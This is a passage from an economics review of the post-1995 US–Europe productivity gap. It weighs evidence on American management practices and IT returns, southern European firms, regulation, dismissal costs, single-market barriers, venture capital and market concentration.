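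Better managers, tougher competitors and looser employment laws would all affect an industry's accounts in much the same way, raising growth in total factor productivity and the amount of IT per hour worked. Industry figures can show that productivity grew faster in American retailing than in European retailing after 1995, but American and French retailers differ in their managers, customers and laws all at once. Data on individual firms, such as Bloom and colleagues' comparison of American-owned and other establishments within Europe, can begin to separate these causes.

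## Evidence from firms: takeovers, management scores and IT

Data on individual firms can show whether American companies keep their advantage with computers when they operate in Europe. Bloom and colleagues tested this in a 2012 study. An American-owned shop and a French-owned shop in Leeds both follow British law, hire British staff and serve British customers. Earlier work had compared American multinationals with foreign ones inside the United States, where the Americans had the home advantage.

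British-owned shops are a less useful comparison for American-owned shops than the French-owned one is. A company that opens branches abroad is probably already better than average, wherever it comes from. The question is therefore whether American owners do better than other foreign owners.

### British establishments, 1995 to 2003

The main data come from surveys by Britain's statistical office of establishments, meaning single shops, offices or factories. They contain 21,746 yearly observations of more than 11,000 establishments, and most of the observations date from after 1999. Unlike the comparable American survey, they include services such as retail and wholesale. They leave out finance, where output is hard to measure. American companies owned about 8% of the establishments, other foreign multinationals 31%, and British companies without foreign operations most of the rest.

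In 2001, output per employee was 24% above the industry average in American-owned establishments and 15% above it in other foreign-owned ones. The gap was much larger for IT capital per employee, which was 52% above the industry average in American-owned establishments and 20% above it in other foreign-owned ones.

After Bloom and colleagues allowed for each establishment's materials, other capital, size, age, region and industry, American-owned establishments still produced 7.1% more than domestic ones, and other foreign-owned ones 3.9% more. Adding IT as an input removed only 0.2 points of the 3.2-point difference between the American-owned and other foreign-owned establishments, so the Americans' larger stock of computers explains very little of it. The return on those computers explains more. The table shows how much higher the output elasticity of IT was under foreign owners than under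 British ones, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Sample | American owners | Other foreign owners |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 0.020 (0.007) | 0.004 (0.005) |
| All industries, each establishment compared with itself over time | 0.009 (0.009) | 0.001 (0.004) |
| IT-using industries, each establishment compared with itself over time | 0.037 (0.014) | 0.000 (0.006) |
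| IT-using industries, before a takeover | −0.067 (0.075) | −0.043 (0.046) |
| IT-using industries, after a takeover | 0.054 (0.027) | 0.007 (0.015) |

In IT-using industries, the elasticity of output with respect to the IT stock was about 0.012 for establishments with British or other non-American owners and 0.049 for American-owned ones. Doubling the IT stock therefore went with about 0.9% more output in the first group and 3.5% more in the second. (The 2012 article gives 1.2% and 4.9%, which are the elasticities themselves.) Across all industries, when each establishment is compared with itself over time, the American advantage is too small to distinguish from zero, so the finding depends on the split between industries. The three economists took that split from Kevin Stiroh's earlier work on the American economy, so they did not choose it to suit their results.

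"Americans Do IT Better" finds that American-owned companies' higher return on IT held up under tests of other explanations. Their apparent returns on materials and buildings were not higher, as they would have been if the companies had shifted profits to Britain on paper or charged higher prices. Japanese and other non-European owners showed no such advantage with IT, which is evidence against the explanation that only the very best firms expand overseas. The parent company's worldwide size made no difference, although larger parents might spread the cost of software over more branches. The advantage was similar in retail and wholesale (0.041) and in the other IT-using industries (0.035). It also remained when IT was measured by the share of workers who used a computer instead of the value of IT capital.

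### How much of the gap this could explain

Bloom and colleagues used the estimate to calculate how much of the transatlantic gap in productivity growth it could account for, putting the gap at 0.8 percentage points a year or more. IT intensity was rising by about 22% a year on both sides of the Atlantic, so an extra elasticity of 0.037 adds roughly 0.8 points a year to growth in output per hour in IT-using industries. Those industries employ about half the workforce, so the effect on the whole economy is about 0.4 points, or half of a 0.8-point gap.

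That estimate is imprecise, because two standard errors either side of 0.037 give anything from about a tenth to nine tenths of the gap. The 0.4 points would also be less than a third of Gordon and Sayed's 1.28-point gap for the market economy. The calculation assumes that American firms that never went abroad earned the same return on IT as those that did.

The American return is also hard to reconcile with how much IT American owners bought. The most profitable share of revenue to spend on IT equals the IT elasticity, so American-owned establishments, with an elasticity four times as high, should have held roughly four times as much IT as others with the same revenue. In IT-using industries, after adjusting for output, they held about 40% more per worker than domestic establishments, while other foreign-owned establishments held about 24% more. The American lead over other foreign owners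 was only about 14%, with borderline statistical significance. Either American owners still had far less IT than they could profitably use, or the estimated return to IT includes the effect of something else they gained along with it.

The size of the return to IT supports the same conclusion. IT capital in the sample averaged about 1% of a year's output. If using a computer for a year costs roughly 30% of its value, IT's share of costs is about 0.3%, so growth accountants would expect an elasticity of output with respect to IT capital near 0.003. The estimate is four times that under British owners and sixteen times that under American owners. IT-using industries have more computers than average, which explains part of the gap but can hardly explain all of it.

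Using data on American companies, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt argued in 2003 that firms which buy computers also build organisational capital, so the gains from both are attributed to computers. A year earlier, with Timothy Bresnahan, they had tried to measure organisation directly by asking companies about teamwork, who decided the pace and method of work, and how far employees took part in decisions. According to *The IT Revolution and Southern Europe's Two Lost Decades* (Schivardi and Schmitz, 2020), IT raised productivity most in companies with better-educated staff or decentralised work. Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton later found something similar in American police departments, where computers improved performance only when combined with particular ways of organising and managing the force. Police departments have no prices or profits, so market power cannot explain that result.

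All of these studies compared American organisations with one another. They support the idea that IT and organisation are complements, but they cannot show whether organisation explains the difference between American and European firms.

### What happened after takeovers

Bloom and colleagues tested whether American companies were simply buying the British establishments that already used computers best. They compared establishments in IT-using industries that were taken over during the period, grouped by type of buyer.

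Before the sale, the establishments that Americans would later buy had no better return on IT than those that British companies would buy; the estimated difference was in fact negative. Afterwards, IT elasticity was 0.054 higher in the American-bought establishments than in the British-bought ones, but only 0.007 higher in those bought by other foreigners. The American gain came in the second and third years (0.066, standard error 0.029) rather than the first (0.019, standard error 0.038), which fits the time a new owner would need to reorganise.

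The takeover evidence is the best in the study that the owner matters, because it follows a change of owner rather than a difference between owners. But it includes only 261 observations from before the takeovers, since a wave of purchases came at the start of the period. The two most important comparisons are between the American estimates before and after the sale, and between American and other foreign buyers after it. Both differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level, which means that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if there were no true difference.

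Buyers also do not choose at random. American buyers preferred larger establishments, and no characteristic other than size predicted an American takeover. The three economists suggest that Americans may also have looked for badly run places that they could turn around, which would fit the negative estimate before the sale. If so, the gain was real for the establishments they bought, but an American owner would achieve a smaller one in a typical British establishment.

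### How the World Management Survey scores a firm

The British data don't cover management, so the takeover results show that American owners brought something with them, but not what it was. Bloom, Van Reenen and later Sadun investigated this with the World Management Survey, which they developed. In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers in London telephoned about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia. The baseline survey covers manufacturers with 50 to 5,000 employees, and the interviewers speak to plant managers.

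The researchers ask 18 questions about four areas of management. Four of the questions concern people: how the firm attracts talent, whether it rewards good performance, whether it promotes people for ability or length of service, and how it deals with poor performers. Interviewers ask open questions, such as how the firm promotes its employees, and keep asking for examples until they can judge the firm's usual practice and mark it from 1 to 5. The managers do not know they are being marked, which removes one reason to describe the firm as they would like it to be. The researchers rescale the marks for each question to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then combine them.

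A firm that dismisses weak performers and pays large bonuses scores high on people management. Bloom and colleagues think it plausible that a higher score means better management, but they don't assume it. They claim only that American firms manage people differently from European ones, and that the American way complements IT. The caution matters because a firm can score low by keeping its staff through a bad year, which may be the right choice where skills take ten years to learn or the law makes dismissal expensive.

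On average, firms in the United States scored more than half a standard deviation above firms elsewhere on questions about managing people. Their subsidiaries in Europe also scored well above those of most other multinationals. German firms also scored high, despite the country's strict labour law.

### Seven European countries

The three economists matched the scores to company accounts and to a commercial survey of computers per worker. The matched sample covers 720 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with 2,555 observations from 1999 to 2006. The elasticities are larger than the British ones because most company accounts do not report materials, so the two sets of estimates cannot be compared directly.

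The IT elasticity was 0.179 (standard error 0.073) higher in American subsidiaries than in domestic firms. Other multinationals had no advantage. Bloom and colleagues then let the return on IT vary with both the owner's nationality and the people management score. A score one standard deviation higher raised the elasticity by 0.140 (0.034), and the American advantage fell to 0.078 (0.072). By that measure, people management accounts for 56% of the American advantage in using IT.

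The remaining 0.078 is not statistically different from zero, and the article concludes that management is the main reason for the American advantage. But the estimate is so imprecise that the remainder could be zero or as large as the original 0.179. If the 56% also applied to the British estimates, management would account for a little over a quarter of the transatlantic gap in growth. Management accounts for much less of the difference in how much IT the firms bought. American subsidiaries had about 30% more computers per worker than domestic firms (0.260 log points), and controlling for management scores reduced this gap only to 0.215 log points.

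When each firm is compared with itself over time, the link between management and the return on IT weakens to 0.128 (0.077), which is significant only at the 10% level. Allowing for the share of employees with degrees, and for the possibility that graduates get more out of computers, lowers it to 0.099 (0.058). The scores for operations, targets and monitoring had no significant link with the return on IT, which suggests that people management is what matters, but also means that the result depends on only four of the 18 questions. The scores come from a single year near the end of the period, so a firm that profited from its computers between 1999 and 2005 could have started paying bonuses because it could afford them.

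Perhaps the biggest limitation is that the management scores cover manufacturers, while most of the American lead in 1995–2005 came from shops, wholesalers and business services. The British data cover those services but include no management scores. So the argument that American shops used computers better because they managed people differently combines results from two separate samples.

### Southern Europe

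If management determines how much a country gains from IT, the differences should also show up within Europe. Schivardi and Schmitz calculate that between 1995 and 2015, output per hour (excluding the effect of non-IT capital) grew by 1.1% a year in Germany, 0.5% in Portugal, and only 0.1% in Italy and Spain. Management scores are lower in southern Europe than in the north, even after allowing for industry and firm size. Across 12 rich countries, management scores had no correlation with productivity growth in 1985–95 and a strong positive one in 1995–2008. Any account of the gap has to explain that change, since southern Europe had the same laws and family firms during its decades of fast growth.

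Italian firms seem to have used less IT than German firms because they wanted less of it, not because it was harder to get. In a 2014 survey, 52% of German firms that wanted to hire IT specialists had trouble doing so, against 30% of Italian ones, and firms in both countries had internet connections of similar speed. Yet Italian firms used less of most types of business software, even among firms of the same size.

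Schivardi and Schmitz repeated the test of whether IT and good management complement each other, using 1,361 firms in eight European countries and the United States. They measured IT by the software a firm used rather than by its computers. When they compared each firm with itself over time, firms with an average management score had no measurable gain from adopting more software, while firms scoring one standard deviation higher gained about 1.4% from a typical increase. This agrees closely with the earlier result, although both studies use the same management survey and the same commercial source on IT. Schivardi and Schmitz caution that their regressions do not prove causation.

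They then built a model to work out what this would mean for a whole country. Each firm in the model has its own level of efficiency, and it can pay a fixed cost to introduce formal management and a further fixed cost to introduce IT. Only the more efficient firms find either worthwhile. Northern and southern Europe are identical in the model except that management works less well in the south. The strength of IT comes from American growth accounts, which imply that it raised American productivity by 13.6% between 1995 and 2008. Comparing the model with and without IT gives each country's gain:

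| | Germany | Italy | Portugal | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average management score | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.124 | −0.232 |
| Gain in productivity from IT | 11.1% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of the actual shortfall against Germany that the model explains | | 35% | 81% | 47% |

Almost all of this shortfall comes from the link between IT and management. Removing that link from the model cut Italy's shortfall from 5.2 points to 0.6 and Spain's from 8.6 to 1.4. Emigration of graduates to the north tripled in the model but accounted for less than 0.2 points in each country. An Italian firm that adopts IT gains 72% as much as a German one, but Italy as a whole gains only 53% as much as Germany, mainly because fewer Italian firms are large and productive enough to adopt it.

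The shares vary with the assumptions, from 26% to 44% for Italy, 35% to 53% for Spain and 61% to 95% for Portugal. Portugal's share is high partly because its actual shortfall was the smallest of the three. Management is the only difference between countries in the model, so the estimated effect of management also includes the effects of anything else that goes with low scores, such as slow courts or small markets. Spain's stock of IT grew 3.7-fold between 1995 and 2014, nearly as much as Germany's, while Italy's grew only 1.5-fold. Spanish firms still gained little, which fits a low return on IT better than low adoption.

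Schivardi and Schmitz also used the model to test an IT subsidy worth 1% of national income. The share of employment in firms that use IT rose by eight or nine percentage points, but productivity fell by 0.3% in Italy and 0.5% in Spain. It fell because the model is built on the assumption that one firm's IT does not benefit other firms, so every firm already has the right amount without a subsidy. Schivardi and Schmitz advise treating this result with caution.

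The model explains less of the gap between the United States and northern Europe. In the model, Germany's gain over 13 years is only 2.5 points below the American one, because its average management score is not far behind. With the people management scores alone, Germany's gain falls from 11.1% to 8.6%, which widens its gap with the United States, but the gap is still much smaller than Italy's or Spain's. On this evidence, differences in management can explain much of why southern Europe fell behind Germany, but rather less of why Germany fell behind the United States.

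In 2017 Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales tested several explanations of the Italian slowdown and concluded that the most likely cause was "familism and cronyism", which kept Italian firms from benefiting from IT. Family firms tend to choose managers for loyalty rather than skill, and such firms score lower on management. Schivardi and Schmitz suggest that slow courts make this worse, because an owner who cannot rely on a judge to discipline a dishonest manager has good reason to appoint a relative.

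Labour law does not explain the timing of Italy's productivity slowdown well. In a 2013 VoxEU column, Fadi Hassan and Gianmarco Ottaviano pointed out that Italian employment rules had been loosening since the mid-1990s, just when productivity stalled, and that by 2013 they were looser than those in Germany and France.

### Where the American practices came from

A comparison within Britain separates where an establishment is from who owns it, but it cannot explain why American owners manage as they do. Bloom and colleagues suggest stronger competition at home, fewer family firms that pass to the eldest son, more graduates and looser labour law. The World Management Survey's *Original Papers* page reports that poor management is more common where competition is weak. If competition is the cause, the American market shaped the practices that the subsidiaries then took to Europe, so conditions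 in America matter indirectly. The British result would still rule out the claim that a European location alone prevents a firm from using computers well.

The management gap is also much older than the productivity gap. In 1947, an American productivity mission under the Marshall Plan, the postwar aid programme for Europe, identified efficient management as the main source of America's advantage. Yet Europe caught up quickly over the following decades. Both teams argue that this was possible because the practices existed long before cheap IT made them so valuable. Bloom and colleagues added in 2012 that another wave of rapid technical change might favour American firms again, and Schivardi and Schmitz expect AI to depend on management much as IT did.

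The evidence that management raises productivity is stronger than the evidence that it raises the return on computers. In India and Mexico, researchers gave management training or consulting to randomly chosen firms, which became more productive. In Italy, an unexpected budget cut ended some of the Marshall Plan study trips to the United States for managers, and Michela Giorcelli found lasting gains in the firms whose managers had gone. These studies are evidence of management's own effect, the exponent a in the formula, rather than of σ, its effect on the return from IT. A direct test of σ would give consultants to one group of European firms, computers to another and both to a third, but no experiment has yet done this.

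Management scores vary widely within each country. The World Management Survey found a long tail of extremely badly managed firms within countries, and Schivardi and Schmitz find that scores are spread in much the same way in each country, around different averages. If the American average is half a standard deviation higher and scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten European firms score above the average American one. None of these studies directly compares the best European firms with the best American ones. However, nationality has no reliably detectable additional effect once the equation for the seven countries includes management scores, so a well-managed French firm should get about as much from its computers as an American subsidiary does.

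The well-managed firms didn't displace the others, and case studies suggest that established firms rarely change how they manage. Much of an industry's productivity growth comes from good firms expanding while bad ones close. In American retailing, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan traced almost all the growth in output per worker to this kind of turnover among shops. A European chain with excellent managers adds little to national productivity if it can't open new branches, or if its worst competitor can stay in business for another twenty years.

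## Comparisons of market size, competition and regulation

Governments have considerable influence over whether well-run chains can open new branches and whether badly run ones survive. In 1993 Italian rules restricted competition far more than American ones, scoring 5.3 against 2.2 on an OECD scale from 0 to 6. In 1998 Americans spent 7.7% of national income on IT, and Italians 4.2%. *Productivity Growth* (Kent, Simon and Smith, 2006), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, compares such figures for 18 rich countries, and those with more restrictive rules generally bought less IT. The figures suggest an explanation in which managers hardly matter and a French company with American rules, customers and investors would become more productive by using computers.

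### Rules on who may compete

Restrictions on market entry can slow the productive use of computers. Firms protected from newcomers may put off an expensive reorganisation, and newcomers that would have built their business around computers never open. The effects also spread to the rest of the economy, because shops and factories buy electricity, transport and telephone service from industries that governments regulate heavily.

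Paul Conway and colleagues at the OECD (2006) estimated how regulation affected IT's share of investment in 18 countries between 1985 and 2003. By their figures, light regulation raised the American share more than four percentage points above the OECD average of 15%, while restrictive rules lowered the share in France, Italy, Portugal and Greece by 2.5 to 3.5 points. Barriers to entry reduced the share most, and the study found no detectable reduction from state ownership. But regulation accounted for only about 12% of the differences between countries. Skills, the size of the service sector and other national characteristics accounted for the rest.

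In *International Comparisons of Productivity Growth* (2002, published in a journal in 2004), Christopher Gust and Jaime Marquez, economists at the US Federal Reserve, compared 13 industrial countries from 1992 to 1999. They concluded that burdensome rules, mostly labour rules, had slowed the adoption of IT and therefore productivity growth. The sample has about a hundred observations at most, and because rules change slowly, the comparison is effectively between 13 countries that also differ in many other ways.

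Both studies argue in two steps, from rules to IT and from IT to productivity. Kent and colleagues looked for a direct effect of rules on productivity. Over ten-year periods, a country that started one point lower on the OECD scale saw its growth in total factor productivity improve by about 0.25 points a year more. The 3.1-point difference between Italy and the United States would then explain about 0.8 points a year, or two-thirds of the actual swing of 1.2 points. Italian growth fell from 1.55% to 0.68% a year, while American growth rose from 1.25% to 1.61%. However, the trend leaves out Japan in the 1990s, where growth collapsed despite fairly light rules. When they used annual data for 1993 to 2004, they found little sign that regulation mattered. They suggest that reforms take years to work. That may be right, but it means the evidence is limited to long averages for a handful of countries.

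The scale is a poor match for the problem because it averages the rules in seven industries, mostly networks such as electricity, rail and telephones, and largely misses the shops and business services where the United States pulled ahead. *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Growth* (Broughel and Hahn, 2020) reviewed 25 peer-reviewed studies for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute. Most of them found that restrictions on entry, products and labour reduce growth. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 studies rely mainly on the same three indices. Eight use a World Bank index that the bank abandoned in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data.

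Evidence from within one country avoids some of these difficulties. *Productivity and entry regulation* (2024) uses official records of Italian firms to study the industries that Italy opened to competition between 2005 and 2019. Productivity in those industries rose by 3 to 8 percentage points as a result, more firms entered and prices fell. Italy's courts and family firms remained in place, so competition seems to have an effect of its own. Spread over 14 years, the gain is 0.2 to 0.6 points a year in those industries alone, while Italy as a whole was falling behind Germany by about one point a year.

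The labour spent complying with regulation probably explains very little of the productivity gap between the United States and Europe. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, an OECD paper, puts the share of European employment devoted to compliance at 3.9% in 2023, up from 3.7% in 2011. The share is lower in the United States, but even if it were zero there, the difference would be under 4% of labour, and the European share barely rose while the productivity gap widened. These figures leave out projects that firms never start because of the rules.

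### The cost of a failed project

*Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind, 2016) starts from the observation that IT made business riskier. Some firms that reorganised around computers did very well, and others wasted their money. Firms can take this risk more easily if they can abandon failures cheaply, and in much of Europe the law makes abandoning them expensive.

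In an invented example, a safe method earns a firm $10,000 a year per worker. A risky system earns $50,000 half the time, and the other half it earns nothing and the firm dismisses the staff. If dismissal costs one month of a worker's output, say $8,000, the risky system earns $21,000 on average and the firm chooses it. If dismissal costs five months' output, or $40,000, the average drops to $5,000 and the firm stays with the safe method. If the risky system had earned only $20,000 when it succeeded before IT, it would have gained $6,000 on average under the loose law and lost $10,000 under the strict one, so firms would have chosen the safe method under both. The strict law therefore did almost no harm until the technology arrived. This is a reply to the standard objection that Europe had the same laws during its decades of fast growth.

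The three economists find that after 1995 productivity varied more between firms in industries that used a lot of IT, and that more jobs were created and lost there. Risky industries were smaller in countries with strict employment protection, and their productivity grew more slowly from the mid-1990s. The same was true where closing a firm was costly for other reasons. In a model fitted to American data, raising the cost of dismissal from one month's output to the European level of five months lowers economy-wide productivity by about 8%.

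That is a large effect, given that the American market economy gained about 13% on the European one between 1995 and 2005, by Gordon and Sayed's growth rates. But the 8% is the total loss from the strict law, including any loss that predates 1995, so it cannot be read as a share of the divergence. The evidence on innovation is also mixed. Bartelsman and colleagues cite a study by Viral Acharya and others in which countries with strict protection produced more patents, perhaps because employees who are hard to dismiss will take more risks.

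Gust and Marquez reached a similar result with their own model, in which a tax on dismissals delays the adoption of IT. The result depends on the technology favouring skilled workers and on firms getting those skills by replacing people. The tax matters much less if a firm can train its existing staff, which may partly explain why strict dismissal laws seem to have done less harm in Germany than in southern Europe.

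### A single market with internal borders

Draghi attributes much of Europe's weakness in technology to the obstacles young companies face when they expand beyond their home country. To protect an invention, they must go through costly procedures in fragmented national systems. He counts around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. *The Myth of the Single Market* (Garicano, 2025) gives more ordinary examples, such as building materials that comply with EU rules but still need national checks, or a care-home company that has to wait for another country to accept its staff's qualifications. Each delay adds to the fixed cost of entering another country.

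Some of the regulation came too late to explain how the gap opened. The EU's data protection regulation, probably its best-known technology law, took effect only in 2018. Barriers between European countries were also higher in the decades when Europe was catching up. ECB (2025) notes that the common market had removed customs duties by 1968, and that the single market, which was meant to remove the other barriers, opened in January 1993. Fragmentation can explain a divergence after 1995 only if it began to hurt productivity more, which is plausible because software made market size more valuable.

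In an attempt to measure the remaining barriers, the IMF estimated that the cost of trading manufactured goods within Europe in 2020 was equivalent to a 44% tariff, compared with 15% between American states (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Europe's Internal Trade Barriers*, 2025). For services, the figure was as high as 110%. Politicians and journalists have widely repeated these numbers, often as if they measured red tape.

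glozematrix, in *Claims about the EU's internal trade barriers are overblown*, explains where they come from. The IMF used a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the frictions between them. Its economists compared trade across borders with trade inside each country, allowed for distance, shared borders, language and similar legal systems, and treated the remaining shortfall as a barrier. They then worked out what tariff would have the same effect.

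The tariff equivalent of a border depends on how strongly trade responds to costs. If trade falls by about 5% for every 1% increase in cost, and countries trade about a sixth as much with each other as the model predicts they would without a border, the border has the same effect as a 44% tariff. If trade falls by 8% for every 1% increase, the same shortfall is equivalent to a tariff of only 26%.

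IEP@BU's *Europe's Internal Tariffs*, from an institute at Bocconi University, objects that the method counts taste as a barrier. Italians mostly drink Italian wine and the French mostly French wine, though no regulation requires it. The same method implies a tariff of 70% on food and 120% on textiles, and it is hard to name a European rule that would restrict trade in clothing that much. Comparison with the American figure of 15% partly corrects for taste, because Americans also prefer local products. The difference between the two figures, about 25% in extra cost, is therefore a better guide than the 44%. It still includes some differences of taste, since French and Italian shoppers probably have less in common than shoppers in Ohio and Indiana. The figure for services means little without an American equivalent, because people everywhere buy some services, such as haircuts, near home.

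Some national rules discourage firms from growing even within one country. French firms, for example, take on extra legal duties once they have 50 employees. Schivardi and Schmitz cite research showing that such thresholds keep French firms small, but also an earlier study that found only a marginal effect in Italy, where small firms are even more common.

### Venture capital

Banks lend against property they can sell if the borrower fails. Software that nobody else wants, or training given to people who have left, is worth little to a bank, and van Ark points to the low collateral value of intangible assets as a problem for European finance. Venture capitalists instead buy shares in many young firms and expect a few big successes to pay for the failures, which suits risky investment in intangibles. Draghi reports that EU funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for American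 and 40% for Chinese funds. Of 147 companies founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

Draghi also notes that nobody has built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the past fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion date from that period. These criteria exclude SAP, the German software company, because it was founded in 1972, just before the period began, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, because it began in 1984 as a joint venture of existing companies. Even so, the contrast is real. Bergeaud describes European research as stuck in "mid-technologies" such as vehicles and household appliances, where the same firms have led for three decades.

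The evidence on venture capital consists mostly of comparisons between Europe and the United States, so cause and effect are uncertain. Investors may put less money into Europe because its fragmented markets offer smaller returns, and Draghi says that young firms go to America for its customers as well as its money. Venture capital affects who creates new technology, but firms such as supermarket chains don't need it to install a stock-control system. Venture capital therefore matters mainly for the technology sector's share of the productivity gap.

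### How high fixed costs produce dominant firms

When a firm pays once for software that lowers its cost of serving each customer, its advantage grows with its sales. *Keeping Up with the US*, a brief by Erixon, Guinea and du Roy from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, puts intangible investment at 23% of value added in the United States and 17% in nine euro-area countries, so this advantage should be more common in America.

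*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and colleagues, uses American census data on firms going back to 1982 to study what happens when an industry's sales shift towards its most productive firms. Sales became more concentrated in a typical industry, and the share of income going to workers fell most where concentration rose most. Workers' share fell mainly because firms that already paid out a small share in wages grew larger, while the share at the average firm changed much less. Productivity also grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated. We would expect these results if the biggest firms won customers by being better. A shift in sales towards more productive firms raises national productivity even if no single firm improves, and a large, unified market lets that shift go further.

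The gain may not last. In the model in Maarten De Ridder's *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (2024), software and similar assets raise a firm's fixed costs and lower the cost of each unit it sells, which can eventually slow growth. Suppose an established firm and a newcomer can each make a product for $10, and the newcomer's version is worth $1.50 more to customers. The newcomer wins the market. If the established firm then buys software that cuts its cost to $8, it can charge $8, while the newcomer cannot charge less than $10. The newcomer now loses, because its product is only $1.50 better. Other potential newcomers then do less research, so fewer new ideas reach the market.

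Productivity therefore rises at first, as the firms with the best software cut their costs and expand, and then grows more slowly than it did before, because the newcomers have given up. De Ridder's model, estimated on data from French and American firms, reproduces a surge in the late 1990s followed by a slowdown. Gordon and Sayed explained the same slowdown as the end of a one-time gain. The timing fits both explanations, but they imply different policies. If De Ridder is right, some of the early US gains led to slower growth later, and authorities might be able to do something about it. AI developers face a similar cost structure, since a frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy.

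### Whether American markets stayed competitive

Explanations that credit the American business environment usually assume that competition is fiercer in the United States. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, disputes this in *The Great Reversal* (2019). In earlier work with Germán Gutiérrez, he found that American markets were more competitive than European ones until the 1990s, but that Europe now has less concentrated industries, lower excess profits and lower regulatory barriers to entry. He argues that European governments made their common regulators more independent than their national ones because no government wanted a common regulator to favour another country's companies. Meanwhile, he argues, American companies spent heavily on lobbying and American authorities became more tolerant of mergers.

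The OECD scores that Kent and colleagues collected show part of this change. Germany's score fell from 4.2 in 1993 to 1.7 in 2002, close to the American 1.4, and Italy's fell from 5.3 to 2.7. Erixon and colleagues make the main argument on the other side. They find that the combined rate of business openings and closures was higher in the United States than in 12 euro-area countries between 2008 and 2020, mostly because more businesses closed there. But they warn that the figures are not really comparable, because the European ones count whole firms and the American ones count single shops and plants, so an American chain that shuts one branch adds to the total.

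Philippon and Autor's team disagree about why the same industries are concentrated. Concentration should go with rising productivity if the biggest firms are winning because they are more efficient, and with rising prices and weak investment if they are winning because nobody stops them. Both have probably happened, in different industries and at different times, with efficient winners more typical of the 1990s.

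Conway and Giuseppe Nicoletti argue that Europe's reforms came too late, because its service industries were still closed to newcomers when cheap IT arrived. That fits 1995–2005, but the expected recovery did not come after European markets opened up. The productivity gap with the United States has widened quickly since 2018, a period in which, on Philippon's evidence, Europe has had the more competitive markets. Weak competition may help to explain why Europe fell behind, but it seems a much less convincing explanation for why Europe has stayed behind.

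### The same EU, different results

Any explanation that treats Europe as a single place has to account for the productivity differences within it. By van Ark's figures, an hour of work in 2025 produced $28 to $29 less in Italy and Spain than in the United States, more than twice the shortfall in France, Germany or the Netherlands. The gap between Germany and Italy is almost as wide as the gap between the United States and the euro area.

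The gap had already opened during the first wave of IT. Barrios and Burgelman (2007), in *Information and Communication Technologies, Market Rigidities and Growth*, a study for the European Commission, calculated that IT added 0.55 percentage points a year to output growth in 11 EU countries between 1995 and 2004, and 1.1 points in the United States. IT's contribution also rose in Europe after the mid-1990s, but mostly in Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg.

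The data from Kent and colleagues allow a rough test. The last column shows how much faster or slower each country's total factor productivity grew in the ten years to 2003 than in the ten years before, in percentage points a year.

| Country | Regulation score, 1993 | Regulation score, 2002 | IT spending, 1998 (% of GDP) | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2 | 1.4 | 7.7 | +0.36 |
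| United Kingdom | 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.6 | +0.05 |
| Sweden | 3.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 | +0.95 |
| Finland | 4.2 | 2.5 | 5.9 | +1.13 |
| Denmark | 4.2 | 1.7 | 6.6 | +0.24 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 1.7 | 5.5 | +0.19 |
| Netherlands | 4.1 | 1.7 | 6.8 | −0.83 |
| Spain | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | −0.73 |
| Italy | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 | −0.87 |

Italy and Spain fit the regulatory explanation, but Finland, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands started with almost the same regulation score and had results ranging from the best in the table to nearly the worst. Some of the Finnish and Swedish gains came from making telephone equipment, at Nokia and Ericsson, rather than from better use of IT. Dismissal law does not fully explain the differences between countries either, because Denmark makes it fairly easy to dismiss staff and Sweden does not.

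Market size explains the differences between countries even less well. Denmark and Finland gained more from IT than Italy did, although they have about five million people each and Italy has nearly sixty million, so Europe's internal borders should hurt their firms more. Australia, also a small market, had almost no IT industry, but Kent and colleagues report that IT investment added more than one percentage point a year to its growth in the 1990s. A big home market probably helps a country produce a company like Google or Microsoft, but it seems to matter much less for whether shops and offices make good use of what those companies sell.

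Finland and Italy both have to follow EU-wide rules, so those rules alone cannot explain why the two countries diverged, though they might explain part of the gap between the EU as a whole and the United States. The euro's effect on southern Europe may help explain Italy's divergence. Schivardi and Schmitz mention research in which the creation of the euro brought cheap foreign capital into the region, much of which went to unproductive firms.

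### Separating managers from their surroundings

Britain comes closest to a natural test of whether regulation explains the gap. In the 1990s it had American-style product-market rules and spent about the same share of its income on IT as the United States, but its productivity growth hardly improved. Bloom and colleagues found that American-owned establishments in Britain still got more out of their computers than other establishments did. This suggests that light product-market rules were not enough, and that American owners contributed something more.

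Bartelsman and colleagues interpret the same finding differently. They suggest that American multinationals transferred to Britain only the systems that had already succeeded at home, where loose dismissal laws kept the cost of failed experiments low. The subsidiary's advantage would then come from its owner, but the owner would have acquired it thanks to those laws. The takeover results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because productivity improves under both when an American owner arrives.

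Firm size raises the same difficulty. Garicano argues that regulations keep southern European firms small, and that small firms cannot spread the cost of IT. In Schivardi and Schmitz's model, bad management keeps these firms small, and they lack IT as a result. Controlling for firm size in a regression will not show which explanation is right.

The estimates also overlap. Schivardi and Schmitz let only management differ between countries, and Bartelsman and colleagues change only the cost of leaving a failed project. Each estimate may therefore include some of the other factor's effect, so the two should not be added together. If the factors are complements, there may not even be a correct way to divide the gap between them. For example, knowing how to reorganise a warehouse does little to raise productivity if the law forbids the changes, and a permissive law does little without that knowledge.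 Kent and colleagues found tentative signs of a similar interaction in their longest data, where loosening product and labour regulation together raised productivity more than loosening either alone.

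## Surveys of who uses AI, and why the rates differ

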